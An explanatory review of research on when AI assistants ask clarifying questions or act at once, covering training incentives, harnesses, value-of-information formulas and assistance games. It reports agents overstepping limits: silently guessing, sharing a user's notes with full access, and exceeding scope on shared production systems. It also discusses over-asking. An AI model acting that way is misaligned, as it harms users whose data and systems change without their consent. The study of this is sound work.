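# How reward training shapes whether AI assistants ask clarifying questions or act at once

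## What choices does an assistant have when a request is incomplete?

Assistants built on large language models now edit files, change databases and write long reports from instructions in ordinary language, which often leave things out. When an instruction is incomplete, the assistant can ask a clarifying question, which is a request to the user for information or permission the task needs, or it can proceed without asking. Its choice depends in large part on what its training rewarded.

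The request "Clean up the customer table before Friday's report" could mean merging duplicate entries, so that a customer who signed up twice appears once, or deleting customers who have stopped buying. Both are ordinary requests, but they give different totals in the report, and deletion may be permanent.

This is an underspecified request, meaning that it leaves open something that affects what the right result is. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines the term by the request together with the available context, so the same wording can be complete in one office and incomplete in another. If the assistant can see that the same person asked for the same clean-up last month and meant duplicates, it has little left to ask.

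People rarely leave things out of a request on purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that they often omit what seems obvious to them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers who used a research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. The study examined 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after reading the answer. In 176 of them, the final wording added information missing from the first. This was most often the scope, such as a period or a place (45%), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). The study examined only queries that users reworded, so these figures don't show how often queries lack such information.

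### Five responses

The assistant can guess without telling the user. It picks one reading of the request, such as deletion, carries it out and reports that the table is clean. The user doesn't have to answer a question first, so this is the fastest option if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the user may not find out until later, if at all. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, operating a computer, shared a user's notes with "Full Access", the default setting, although the instruction indicated that the user knew the recipient only slightly.

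How much an agent's chance of acting correctly falls depends on what the request leaves out. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents maintenance jobs such as deleting old branches or clearing caches, and varied only the wording of the instruction. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When it used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several candidates, the figure fell to 8.6%. The customer request has a vague verb and a fairly clear object. That kind of vagueness lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. More worrying, the agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

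A second response is to state an assumption and go on: "I am treating 'clean up' as merging duplicates, and I have left inactive customers alone." The user can read this in a few seconds and object. This protects the report only if the user reads the line in time, and the records only if the assistant can undo the step. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, research agents that stated an assumption lost more answer quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Two things weaken this as evidence against stating assumptions. The gaps that agents notice may be the worse ones, as the researchers suggest. The test also scored the first report, with no user there to read the assumption and correct it, and most of the value of stating an assumption would come from that correction.

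The assistant can also look for the missing fact itself. Last month's report may list the number of active customers, or an old script may show what "clean up" meant the last time. Looking takes none of the user's attention, but it takes computing and makes the user wait. *LHAW* (2026), a test set of long tasks with details removed, classes a gap as benign if the agent can infer the detail, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. The search can also fail. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks and found that when a request left the context unclear, such as which data source to use, agents used on average 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than they did on complete requests, without succeeding more often. Some facts aren't written down at all, and the user may be the only one who knows, for example, whether the sales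 director wants lapsed customers in Friday's figures.

The assistant can also ask a question, such as "Should I merge duplicates, or remove inactive customers as well?" The user then has to read it, think and reply, and the work waits meanwhile. If the user is travelling until Friday morning, the work may miss the deadline. How much the user gains from the exchange depends on the question. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, includes a request to "organize" a list, which is ambiguous in much the same way as "clean up". One model, listed as GPT-5 Coder, asked whether "organize" meant sorting the list, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and the handling of an ID, and got to the sorting order only on its third turn. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted by ID in ascending order. Qwen2.5-Coder's behaviour comes close to over-asking, which means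 asking questions whose answers are already available or would not improve the result enough to justify the user's effort. Whether a question is worth asking depends on whether the expected gain from the answer outweighs the interruption.

The fifth response is to do the safe part first and ask about the rest. The assistant copies the table, merges the obvious duplicates in the copy, lists the customers with no recent orders, and asks before it deletes anyone. The user can then answer by looking at an actual list, and most of the work is done whatever the reply, though some of it may be wasted. An assistant can also seek approval before a costly step when the request has only one reading. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks of this kind, such as one where an item's price has risen and the agent should confirm before it buys. The difficulty with doing the safe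 part first is knowing which part is safe. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the intended scope far more often on shared systems such as traffic routing and alerting (60 to 77% of runs) than on bounded objects such as a single branch or file (38% or less), because a change that looks local in a shared system affects everything that depends on it. Changing a customer table that feeds the billing system carries the same risk.

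*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites another list of responses, by Herlihy and colleagues: hedging, refusal, clarification and interrogation. Refusal is rare for harmless requests, and it never exceeded 2.5% of runs in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

Here, speed means how soon the user has a usable result. Thoroughness means everything the assistant does to make sure the result is right, including reading files, checking its own work and asking questions. An assistant can be thorough without asking anything if it reads the old script, merges the duplicates and checks the totals against last month's report. If it instead asks the user five questions, four of which the script would have answered, it is slow and not very thorough.

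### Where the habits come from

Training runs in stages, and a clarifying question fares differently in each.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text contains many questions, along with articles and answers whose writers already knew what they meant to say. The model learns how questions sound and where they tend to occur, but the objective doesn't measure whether a question got anyone what they needed, so pretraining neither rewards nor penalises the choice to ask.

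Next, developers train the model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. The model can learn to ask clarifying questions if the examples include them, but if every example pairs a request with a full answer, it has no examples of asking to learn from. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had to create examples with clarifying questions for their experiments in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They had GPT-4 write the questions for two sets of 4,400 queries, then trained smaller models on them.

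In preference training, which comes next, annotators compare two or more replies to the same conversation and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Whether a clarifying question scores well depends on the annotators. They usually judge only the next reply, without seeing the conversation that would follow a question. Zhang and colleagues suspect this makes annotators favour complete but presumptuous answers.

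The last stage is reinforcement learning on outcome rewards. The model attempts a task many times, receives a score for the final result, such as whether the tests pass, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to high scores. Asking a question raises the score only if someone replies and the reply improves the result. If nobody is there, asking uses up a turn or ends the run with the work undone, which is scored as failure. For example, if the only test for the customer table is that no duplicates remain, a model that merges records without asking gets full marks, while one that asks a sensible question and receives no reply gets none.

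The training tasks may also leave nothing to ask about. Wen and colleagues write that developers typically train research agents on fully specified queries, so the agents never encounter a case in which asking would have helped. Ji and colleagues make the stronger claim that rewards for completion favor acting over asking. That is a reasonable inference from how finished products behave, but their tests cannot show it because they did not vary the training.

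### The harness and the simulated user

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it context and tools and runs its actions. For example, the model proposes a database command, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. The harness also determines how the model can ask the user a question. It may provide a dedicated tool for this, or the model may have to end its turn with the question, with no guarantee that anyone will read it.

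A clarification rate (the share of runs or turns with at least one clarifying question) describes a model in a particular harness. Ji and colleagues ran one OpenAI model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses. It asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. They conjecture that a built-in tool for asking explains the gap, but they still regard the tendency to ask as mainly a property of the model. Huang and colleagues, however, found that request rates varied more between harnesses than between models. Their comparison is the better one on this point because they tested every pairing of five models and four harnesses, while Ji and colleagues had only two models that ran in more than one harness.

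Researchers cannot easily hire people to answer thousands of questions from agents, so most studies use a simulated user, which is a language model or script that answers in the user's place. Chen and colleagues give theirs a short list of questions and answers containing exactly the information they removed from the request. If the agent's question matches an item, the simulated user gives that answer in its own words. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself." Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies by hand and judged 4 to be wrong. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor model that reviews each reply before the agent receives it.

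Such checks make the simulated user's replies accurate, but it still does not behave like a busy person. It answers at once, shows no annoyance at repeated questions, and usually has a clear goal. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concede in *Ambig-SWE* that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users. Studies of this kind therefore measure the value of an answer better than the burden of giving one.

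### Noticing, deciding and using the answer

An assistant that deletes the wrong customers may have failed in any of three ways. It may not have noticed that "clean up" could mean two things, it may have noticed but acted without asking, or it may have asked and then mishandled a good answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues split their tests along similar lines, and the error analysis by Chen and colleagues contains examples of all three failures. Each has a different remedy, so it helps to treat noticing, asking and using the answer as separate abilities.

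It can be hard for an assistant to notice that a request is incomplete. Running the same request several times should produce varied results if the request is open to interpretation, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that coding models can instead settle on a single wrong reading. Ten runs on the customer table might all merge duplicates, and their agreement would not be evidence of what the user meant. Noticing that something is missing also differs from knowing what it is. *QuestBench* (2025), which uses logic, planning and arithmetic problems with one fact removed, found only weak correlations between the two.

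Deciding whether to ask is a separate step from noticing that a request is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to ten models. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time. When given the same questions to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the recognition rates overstate their ability a little, but the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is still very wide. The models tested are old by now (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Qwen2.5).

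Some methods use instructions that separate judging how incomplete a request is from deciding whether to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent first rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A model that always asks would have a high clarification rate, so a high rate does not prove good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which reports on a training method of the same name, scores decisions on both complete and vague requests. It found that methods with similar rates of asking on vague requests could differ substantially in how often they decided correctly overall.

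The ability to use the answer is the easiest to take for granted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed that Qwen 3 Coder searched the code for the files it had to change even after the simulated user had told it which ones they were. It solved slightly fewer problems with this information (52.4%) than without it (55.4%). Li and colleagues designed their test around this ability. An agent questions a simulated client about a piece of software, in tasks derived from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork. The researchers then save what the agent has learned and start two runs from that point, one that answers questions about the requirements and one that builds the software. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of nine models at building, scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67 of 100 tasks. An agent can evidently explain what the client wants and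 still fail to deliver it, though the two scores are not directly comparable because answers can earn partial credit and the software must pass every test.

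## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Decision theorists call the gain from an answer, averaged over the possible answers, the value of information. The simplest way to weigh it against the effort and delay of asking uses four numbers. The most likely reading of the request is right with probability p. Work based on the right reading is worth V to the user, work based on the wrong one causes a loss of L, and the effort and delay of a question amount to a loss of c. This assumes for now that the answer always shows which reading is right.

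An assistant that goes ahead on the likeliest reading delivers pV − (1−p)L on average. An assistant that asks first always does the right work and delivers V − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better when

(1−p)(V+L) > c

The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the difference between right and wrong work.

Suppose the assistant with the customer table thinks it 70% likely that "clean up" means merging duplicates. The right clean-up is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth −4, in any unit, and being asked a question takes away c. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 on average. Asking is worth 10 − c, so it is better than guessing if c is less than 4.2.

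Now suppose the most likely reading, still at 70%, is that the user wants to delete the inactive customers, and that no backup exists. A wrong deletion carries a penalty of 100. Guessing now has an expected value of −23, so asking is better whenever its penalty is below 33. The assistant is as sure as before, and only the stakes have changed. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" treats the two cases alike, although a question with a penalty of 5 is worth asking only in the second.

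The figure of 33 still slightly overstates the value of asking, because it compares asking with a reckless guess. The assistant could instead merge the duplicates, which is right with probability 0.3 and loses only 4 if wrong. Merging is worth 0.2 on average, so asking improves on it by at most 9.8. The full calculation compares asking with the best action the assistant could take without asking, which may not be the one that follows the most likely reading.

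Many mistakes can also be fixed afterwards. If the user spots a wrong result and repair costs r, the user ends up with V either way, and acting without asking costs (1−p)r on average. The assistant should therefore ask when (1−p)r > c. If restoring the table from a copy costs 2, the question is worth at most 0.6, so an assistant whose question would cost 1 should merge first and let the user object. If the merged table has already gone to the billing system and repair costs 40, the question is worth up to 12.

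An easy fix helps only if someone notices the mistake. If the user overlooks one wrong result in ten, and each overlooked result means the full loss of 14 (V + L), the value of the question rises from 0.6 to 0.3 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 14) = 0.96. Stating the assumption makes the mistake easier to notice, which strengthens the case for acting first.

### When the assumptions fail

The user may not know the answer. If the chance of a usable answer is k, and the assistant has to guess otherwise, the value of the question shrinks to k(1−p)(V+L). When k is 0.5, the value falls from 4.2 to 2.1. The wording of the question affects k. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, give the example of someone who wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is useful and easy to answer. A question about the make of the wifi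 card is easy to answer but useless, and one that names an exact kernel build will probably get "no" or "I do not know". Some users may be unable to answer a question however it is worded, because they are still finding out what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study such people and point out that methods for inferring preferences can fail when they assume users already know what they want. Such a user may learn more from a rough draft than from a question.

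The user may also be away. Suppose each hour of delay counts as a loss of 1, and the user has a 25% chance of seeing the message in any given hour. The average wait is then four hours. If the question also takes one unit of effort to answer, the total loss is 5, more than the 4.2 the question is worth. The assistant can reduce this loss by working on other parts of the job while it waits.

Even a user who is present may be busy. A question that carries a penalty of 1 between meetings might carry a penalty of 6 during one, and then the assistant should hold it back. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty to every question in its experiments, and concedes that mental effort is much harder to model than a fixed penalty.

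The assistant may also misjudge p. If p is 0.7 but the assistant believes it is 0.95, it values the question at 0.7 when the question is worth 4.2. If asking costs 2, the assistant guesses instead, and the user is worse off by 2.2 on average. Underestimating p leads the assistant to ask too often. The assistant can't safely estimate p by running the request several times and counting how often the results agree, because coding models can agree on a wrong reading, as the previous section described.

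Dong and colleagues tested how well the rule works when a language model has to estimate the numbers itself. The model lists the user's possible goals and gives each a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, updates the probabilities after each one, and calculates how much better its best action would then be. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the cost of asking, and stops asking when no question has a positive net gain. The method needs no extra training.

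In one test, the model played twenty questions to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of several simpler rules, each tuned to that penalty. At higher penalties it did worse than the best simple rule. It scored 1.38 against 2.28 at 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where never asking would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would have asked nothing at 0.20, which suggests that the model's estimates of the value of asking were too high. Its confidence was also less reliable for diseases, which carried most of the points, than for animals.

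### From decision analysis to ranked questions

Dong and colleagues credit the calculation to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966), which treat information as something a decision-maker can buy before choosing.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to software that might interrupt its user. Each time the user opened an email in Outlook, a Microsoft Research program called LookOut used a text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting or see the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with its best guess filled in.

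Horvitz gave each of these options one value for when the user wants the service and another for when the user doesn't. Suppose the right move (acting when the service is wanted, doing nothing when it isn't) is worth 1, the wrong move 0, and asking 0.8 in both cases. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.2, acting is best above 0.8, and asking is best in between. If the user is deep in other work and asking is worth only 0.6, asking is best only between 0.4 and 0.6. If asking is worth less than 0.5, it is never the best option.

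LookOut's users could set these values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on longer messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut timed its offers of help by the length of the message. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew it, and did so sooner when the user seemed unlikely to want help. When an email gave no definite time, LookOut opened a week of the calendar, an early example of an assistant doing the safe part of a task and leaving the rest to the user.

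LookOut had only one thing to ask about. A request for help with a computer problem invites dozens of questions, and Rao and Daumé built a model to rank them by the expected value of perfect information. This is the average gain from learning a fact for certain before deciding. In the customer-table example it is 4.2, because there the answer settles everything. For a forum post and a candidate question q, their model computes

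EVPI(q) = Σ P(answer | post, q) × U(post + answer)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, P is the probability of getting each one, and U measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula leaves out the cost of asking and the value of the post as it stands. Neither matters for the ranking if all questions cost the same, but without them the model cannot tell whether to ask at all.

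Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 sets of post, question and answer from three StackExchange computing forums and trained the model on about 80% of them. For each post, the model ranked ten questions, made up of the one someone had actually asked and nine asked about similar posts. Pairs of experts then judged the questions for 500 posts. At least one of the two experts called the model's top choice best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value step. Once Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the neural models no longer differed significantly, so the expected-value step added little. The experts rarely picked the same best question, although they usually found each other's choice acceptable. This is somewhat encouraging for an assistant, because a post often has several questions worth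 asking.

### Several agents and one busy person

People now run several agents at once, so the agents' questions compete for one person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this case in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Each agent has one task with one missing fact. In each period, it can search existing records for the fact or work on steps that don't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching while it waits. In each period, the person is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay, search, question sent and answer given, and the aim is to finish all the tasks with the lowest total penalty.

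Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and after four failures, the next has about a 4% chance. An agent with no other work left should therefore search until it reaches a certain number of failures, which depends on the penalty for sending a question, and then ask. In this example, it should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failure if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

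Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner than an idle one. An idle agent loses time while it waits for a reply, so it may do better to search for the answer first. An agent with work to do loses nothing by waiting, whereas a search would take time away from the work. In their example, adding one unit of work makes it best to ask immediately and raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can also make it best to ask earlier. In the example of this, the person again answers more often, but the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. A low clarification rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent makes good use of the person's time.

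When several agents have questions for the same person, scoring each task on its own can't determine which question the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose missing fact is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing fact probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a task C arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B's question first while A's agent searches the records. That agent will probably find the fact itself, which leaves the person free for C.

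The proposed solution, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, accounts for tasks having to share one person's attention. For every pair of tasks, it computes how much the total penalty rises when they share one person instead of having one each. Suppose two stalled tasks incur penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay, and the person is available half the time. The task with the smaller penalty waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds these extra penalties to the penalty for each task on its own, and in every period picks the plan with the lowest expected total.

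The researchers compared the pairwise policy with four others. "Singleton" weighs searching against asking for each task but ignores the other tasks. "Always Ask" never searches and asks the most urgent question first, while "Random-order Ask" does the same in random order. "Search Once Then Ask" finishes the independent work, searches once, and asks if that fails. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the average cost exceeded the optimum by 0.07% for the pairwise policy, 1.24% for Singleton, 30.9% for Always Ask, 43.1% for Search Once Then Ask and 58.8% for Random-order Ask. Most of the saving over the last three therefore comes from weighing searching against asking for each task. Accounting for congestion matters more as the number of tasks grows. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12.1% lower than Singleton's.

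In a case study, language-model agents did the work themselves. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a maximum time, which the person had not stated. The independent work was to pick out each supplier's current quote and calculate the full cost including delivery. A search returned six documents, and in 24% of first searches one of them would contain the real limit. The others were decoys, such as drafts and the limits for other purchases. A script played the person. The researchers ran ten sets of four purchases in each of four settings, with these average costs:

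| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Singleton | Always Ask | Search Once Then Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

When the person is always available and search costs are high, asking works as well as any alternative. Coordination matters most when search costs are high and the person's availability is limited. A successful search then saves an agent about 4.5 in waiting and answering costs. With a 24% chance of success, a search is worth about 1.1, which is less than its cost of 1.5, so Singleton agents never search. The pairwise policy does search, because a success also frees the person for the other three purchases. It asked 3.0 questions per set, compared with Singleton's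 4.0, and saved 11.2% on average. The saving varied widely across the ten sets (a standard deviation of 27.2%), though the model predicts a similar average of 9.4%.

The agents made no mistakes in 640 supplier choices, so the cost differences come entirely from who asked and when, and the study did not test what happens when an agent believes a decoy. A larger limitation is that agents in the model never act on a guess. Wang and colleagues leave guessing to future work, so their results don't cover the choice between asking first and fixing mistakes later. The policy also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Wrong estimates raised its average excess cost to at most 0.74%, but to about 10% in the worst single case.

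### Assistance games

In all of these systems, a designer wrote the rule for asking, whereas in an assistance game, asking follows from the goal that the designer gives the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The human knows what the reward depends on, while the robot has only a probability for each possibility and learns more by watching the human. The robot is scored on the human's actual reward, even where it differs from the robot's current estimate.

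In such a game, both players get V if the assistant cleans up the customer table as the user meant and −L if it doesn't, and both lose c, the effort of answering, if the assistant asks. The policy that earns the most is to ask exactly when (1−p)(V+L) is greater than c. Training needs no bonus for questions and no special penalty for useless ones, since those already reduce the shared reward without improving anything. A similar argument applies to permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot unsure of what the human wants has a reason to let the human switch it off, provided the human is reasonably rational.

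The human also gains by teaching the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human who can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that sees this may conclude that the human strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the human has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

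This works only if the robot understands one of each as a signal. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what the human would have done with other goals. Finding the best pair of strategies therefore means choosing a human action for every possible goal. With two actions and 20 goals, there are about a million combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid this exponential growth, but the robot must still plan ahead while unsure of the goal, which is itself hard.

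*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost reward. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and uses those predictions to search for good actions. It built about 27% of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This shows that large assistance games are workable, but it provides little direct evidence about clarifying questions, since the assistant learned from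 what players built and corrected and never asked them anything in words.

The other obstacle is modeling the human accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated players trained only to earn reward built far faster than real people and predicted people's moves badly. The better models combined planning with imitation of recorded play. Real users also depart from the game's assumptions. A team may want conflicting things from one assistant, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that its members may then strategically mislead the assistant about their preferences. The user may also see only part of the situation, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives surprising cases in which it is best for the assistant to defer less when the user is better informed.

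Laidlaw and colleagues have sketched, but not yet tried, a version for language models in which chat messages are the moves, one model plays a user with a hidden task, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. Because the score covers the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask about whatever the first message left out. Simulated users tend to be more patient than real people, so the assistant may learn a value of c that is too low and ask real people too many questions.

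## Why can preference training favour answers over questions?

An assistance game scores the assistant on how the whole conversation turns out for the user, whereas annotators in preference training usually judge only its next reply. Nobody can write an exact formula for a good reply, so developers use the annotators' judgments instead, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

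Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, write the difference as two objectives. A chatbot serves its users best if it maximises the average of

U(goal, request, reply, everything that follows)

where U is how useful the conversation is to a person with that goal. Training on annotators' marks maximises the average of

U(goal, request, reply)

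This shorter expression leaves out the benefit of a question because that benefit comes only after the user answers. The average also covers the goals that annotators imagine behind a request, which may differ from users' actual goals.

Suppose an annotator has to choose between two replies to "Clean up the customer table before Friday's report". The first asks whether to merge duplicates or remove inactive customers. The second reports that 212 duplicate records have been merged and gives the new total. The second looks finished, while the first has produced nothing yet. To judge the first fairly, the annotator would have to imagine the user's answer and the work that followed it. An annotator who also takes "clean up" to mean merging duplicates won't notice that the second reply made an assumption.

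### From annotators' marks to a clarification rate

The reward model has to turn these marks into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Each reply y has a score r(y), and the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. By the same formula, A's score minus B's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins.

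An assistant trained only to raise its score can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

average of r(y) − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution gives each reply the probability

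π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on the marks without building a separate reward model, aims at the same solution.

In an invented example, ten annotators compare a direct answer with a clarifying question. The answer fits how six of them read the request, and all six prefer it. The other four read the request differently, but only two of them choose the question. The other two choose the answer anyway because it looks complete. The answer therefore wins eight of the ten comparisons, and the reward gap is ln(8/2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

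Before preference training, the model asked 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training divides those odds by e^(1.39/0.5), or 16, leaving odds of 0.0156. The model now asks about 1.5% of the time. Annotators preferred answers to questions by eight to two, but the trained model gives more than sixty answers for every question it asks.

The result depends heavily on β. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which examines how training narrows a model's range of views, ran DPO on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with β set to 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. In the invented example, those values would reduce the clarification rate from 20% to 11%, 1.5%, 0.02% and practically zero, respectively. These figures show how a moderate preference can nearly eliminate a behaviour, but they aren't forecasts, because real training stops before it reaches the exact solution.

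Yet the question was the better reply. With the earlier values for the customer table (10 for the right clean-up, −4 for the wrong one), a guess that suits six users in ten is worth 4.4 on average. Asking first is worth 9 if answering the question takes the user 1 unit of effort.

Showing annotators the rest of the conversation would only partly correct this. The two who chose the answer for its completeness would see that it was wrong for them and switch to the question. The other six would still prefer the answer, because it was right and spared them a question. The answer would now win six to four, and the clarification rate would fall to 10%. The answer saves six people 1 unit each and leaves four people 13 units worse off each, but a comparison records only which reply won. Zhang and colleagues' training method, in which simulated users finish the conversation, avoids this problem by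 ranking replies by the share of users they serve.

A reward model also has to score replies to requests that were not in its training data. If annotators reasonably mark down needless questions on complete requests, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to questions in general, including those about vague requests. Preference training could therefore discourage useful questions even if every annotator's rating was fair.

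### Do the labels really disfavour questions?

The calculation so far assumes an eight-to-two vote, which has to be checked against real labels. The researchers who proposed the explanation did so tentatively. Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that single-turn labelling is the cause, and Herlihy and colleagues "conjecture" the same.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined the labels in seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two replies with a handful of recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the two replies were equally long.

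In Anthropic's 2022 dataset HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a response's win rate by 7 points. This feature appeared in 24% of the comparisons. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered the win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on this dataset may simply learn to avoid any uncertainty.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, where people judge replies to their own prompts, show no clear preference for answering at once or asking first. Answering at once without clarifying questions was associated with a 3-point lower win rate, and asking questions or adding caveats before answering with a 4-point lower one, even though the two features are close to opposites.

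Seven points is a much weaker preference than the eight-to-two vote in the invented example. If it means that direct advice wins 53.5% of comparisons, the reward gap is 0.14, a tenth of the gap in that example. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the clarification rate would fall only from 20% to 16%. The weight would have to be 0.05 for the rate to fall to 1.5%. However, the 7 points are an average over all kinds of requests. The preference could be stronger for vague requests, or it could come mostly from complete requests where the direct answer was rightly preferred. The estimate is also a correlation, and the questions in HH-RLHF came from 2022 models, which may not have asked good ones.

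Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted questions in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model judged the replies. Questions of any kind appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones, so about 43% of the replies containing a question were preferred. This is again a mild lean against questions, and the count includes polite closing questions that clarify nothing. The result suggests that the lean isn't limited to human annotators. Like a person, a model that judges one reply at a time can't see the later conversation.

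### What happened to models during preference training

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether preference training changes how often models ask. They studied "grounding acts", things people say to make sure they understand each other. A clarification checks something the other person has said. For example, when a student says she leads her class, her teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more information, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement just signals understanding.

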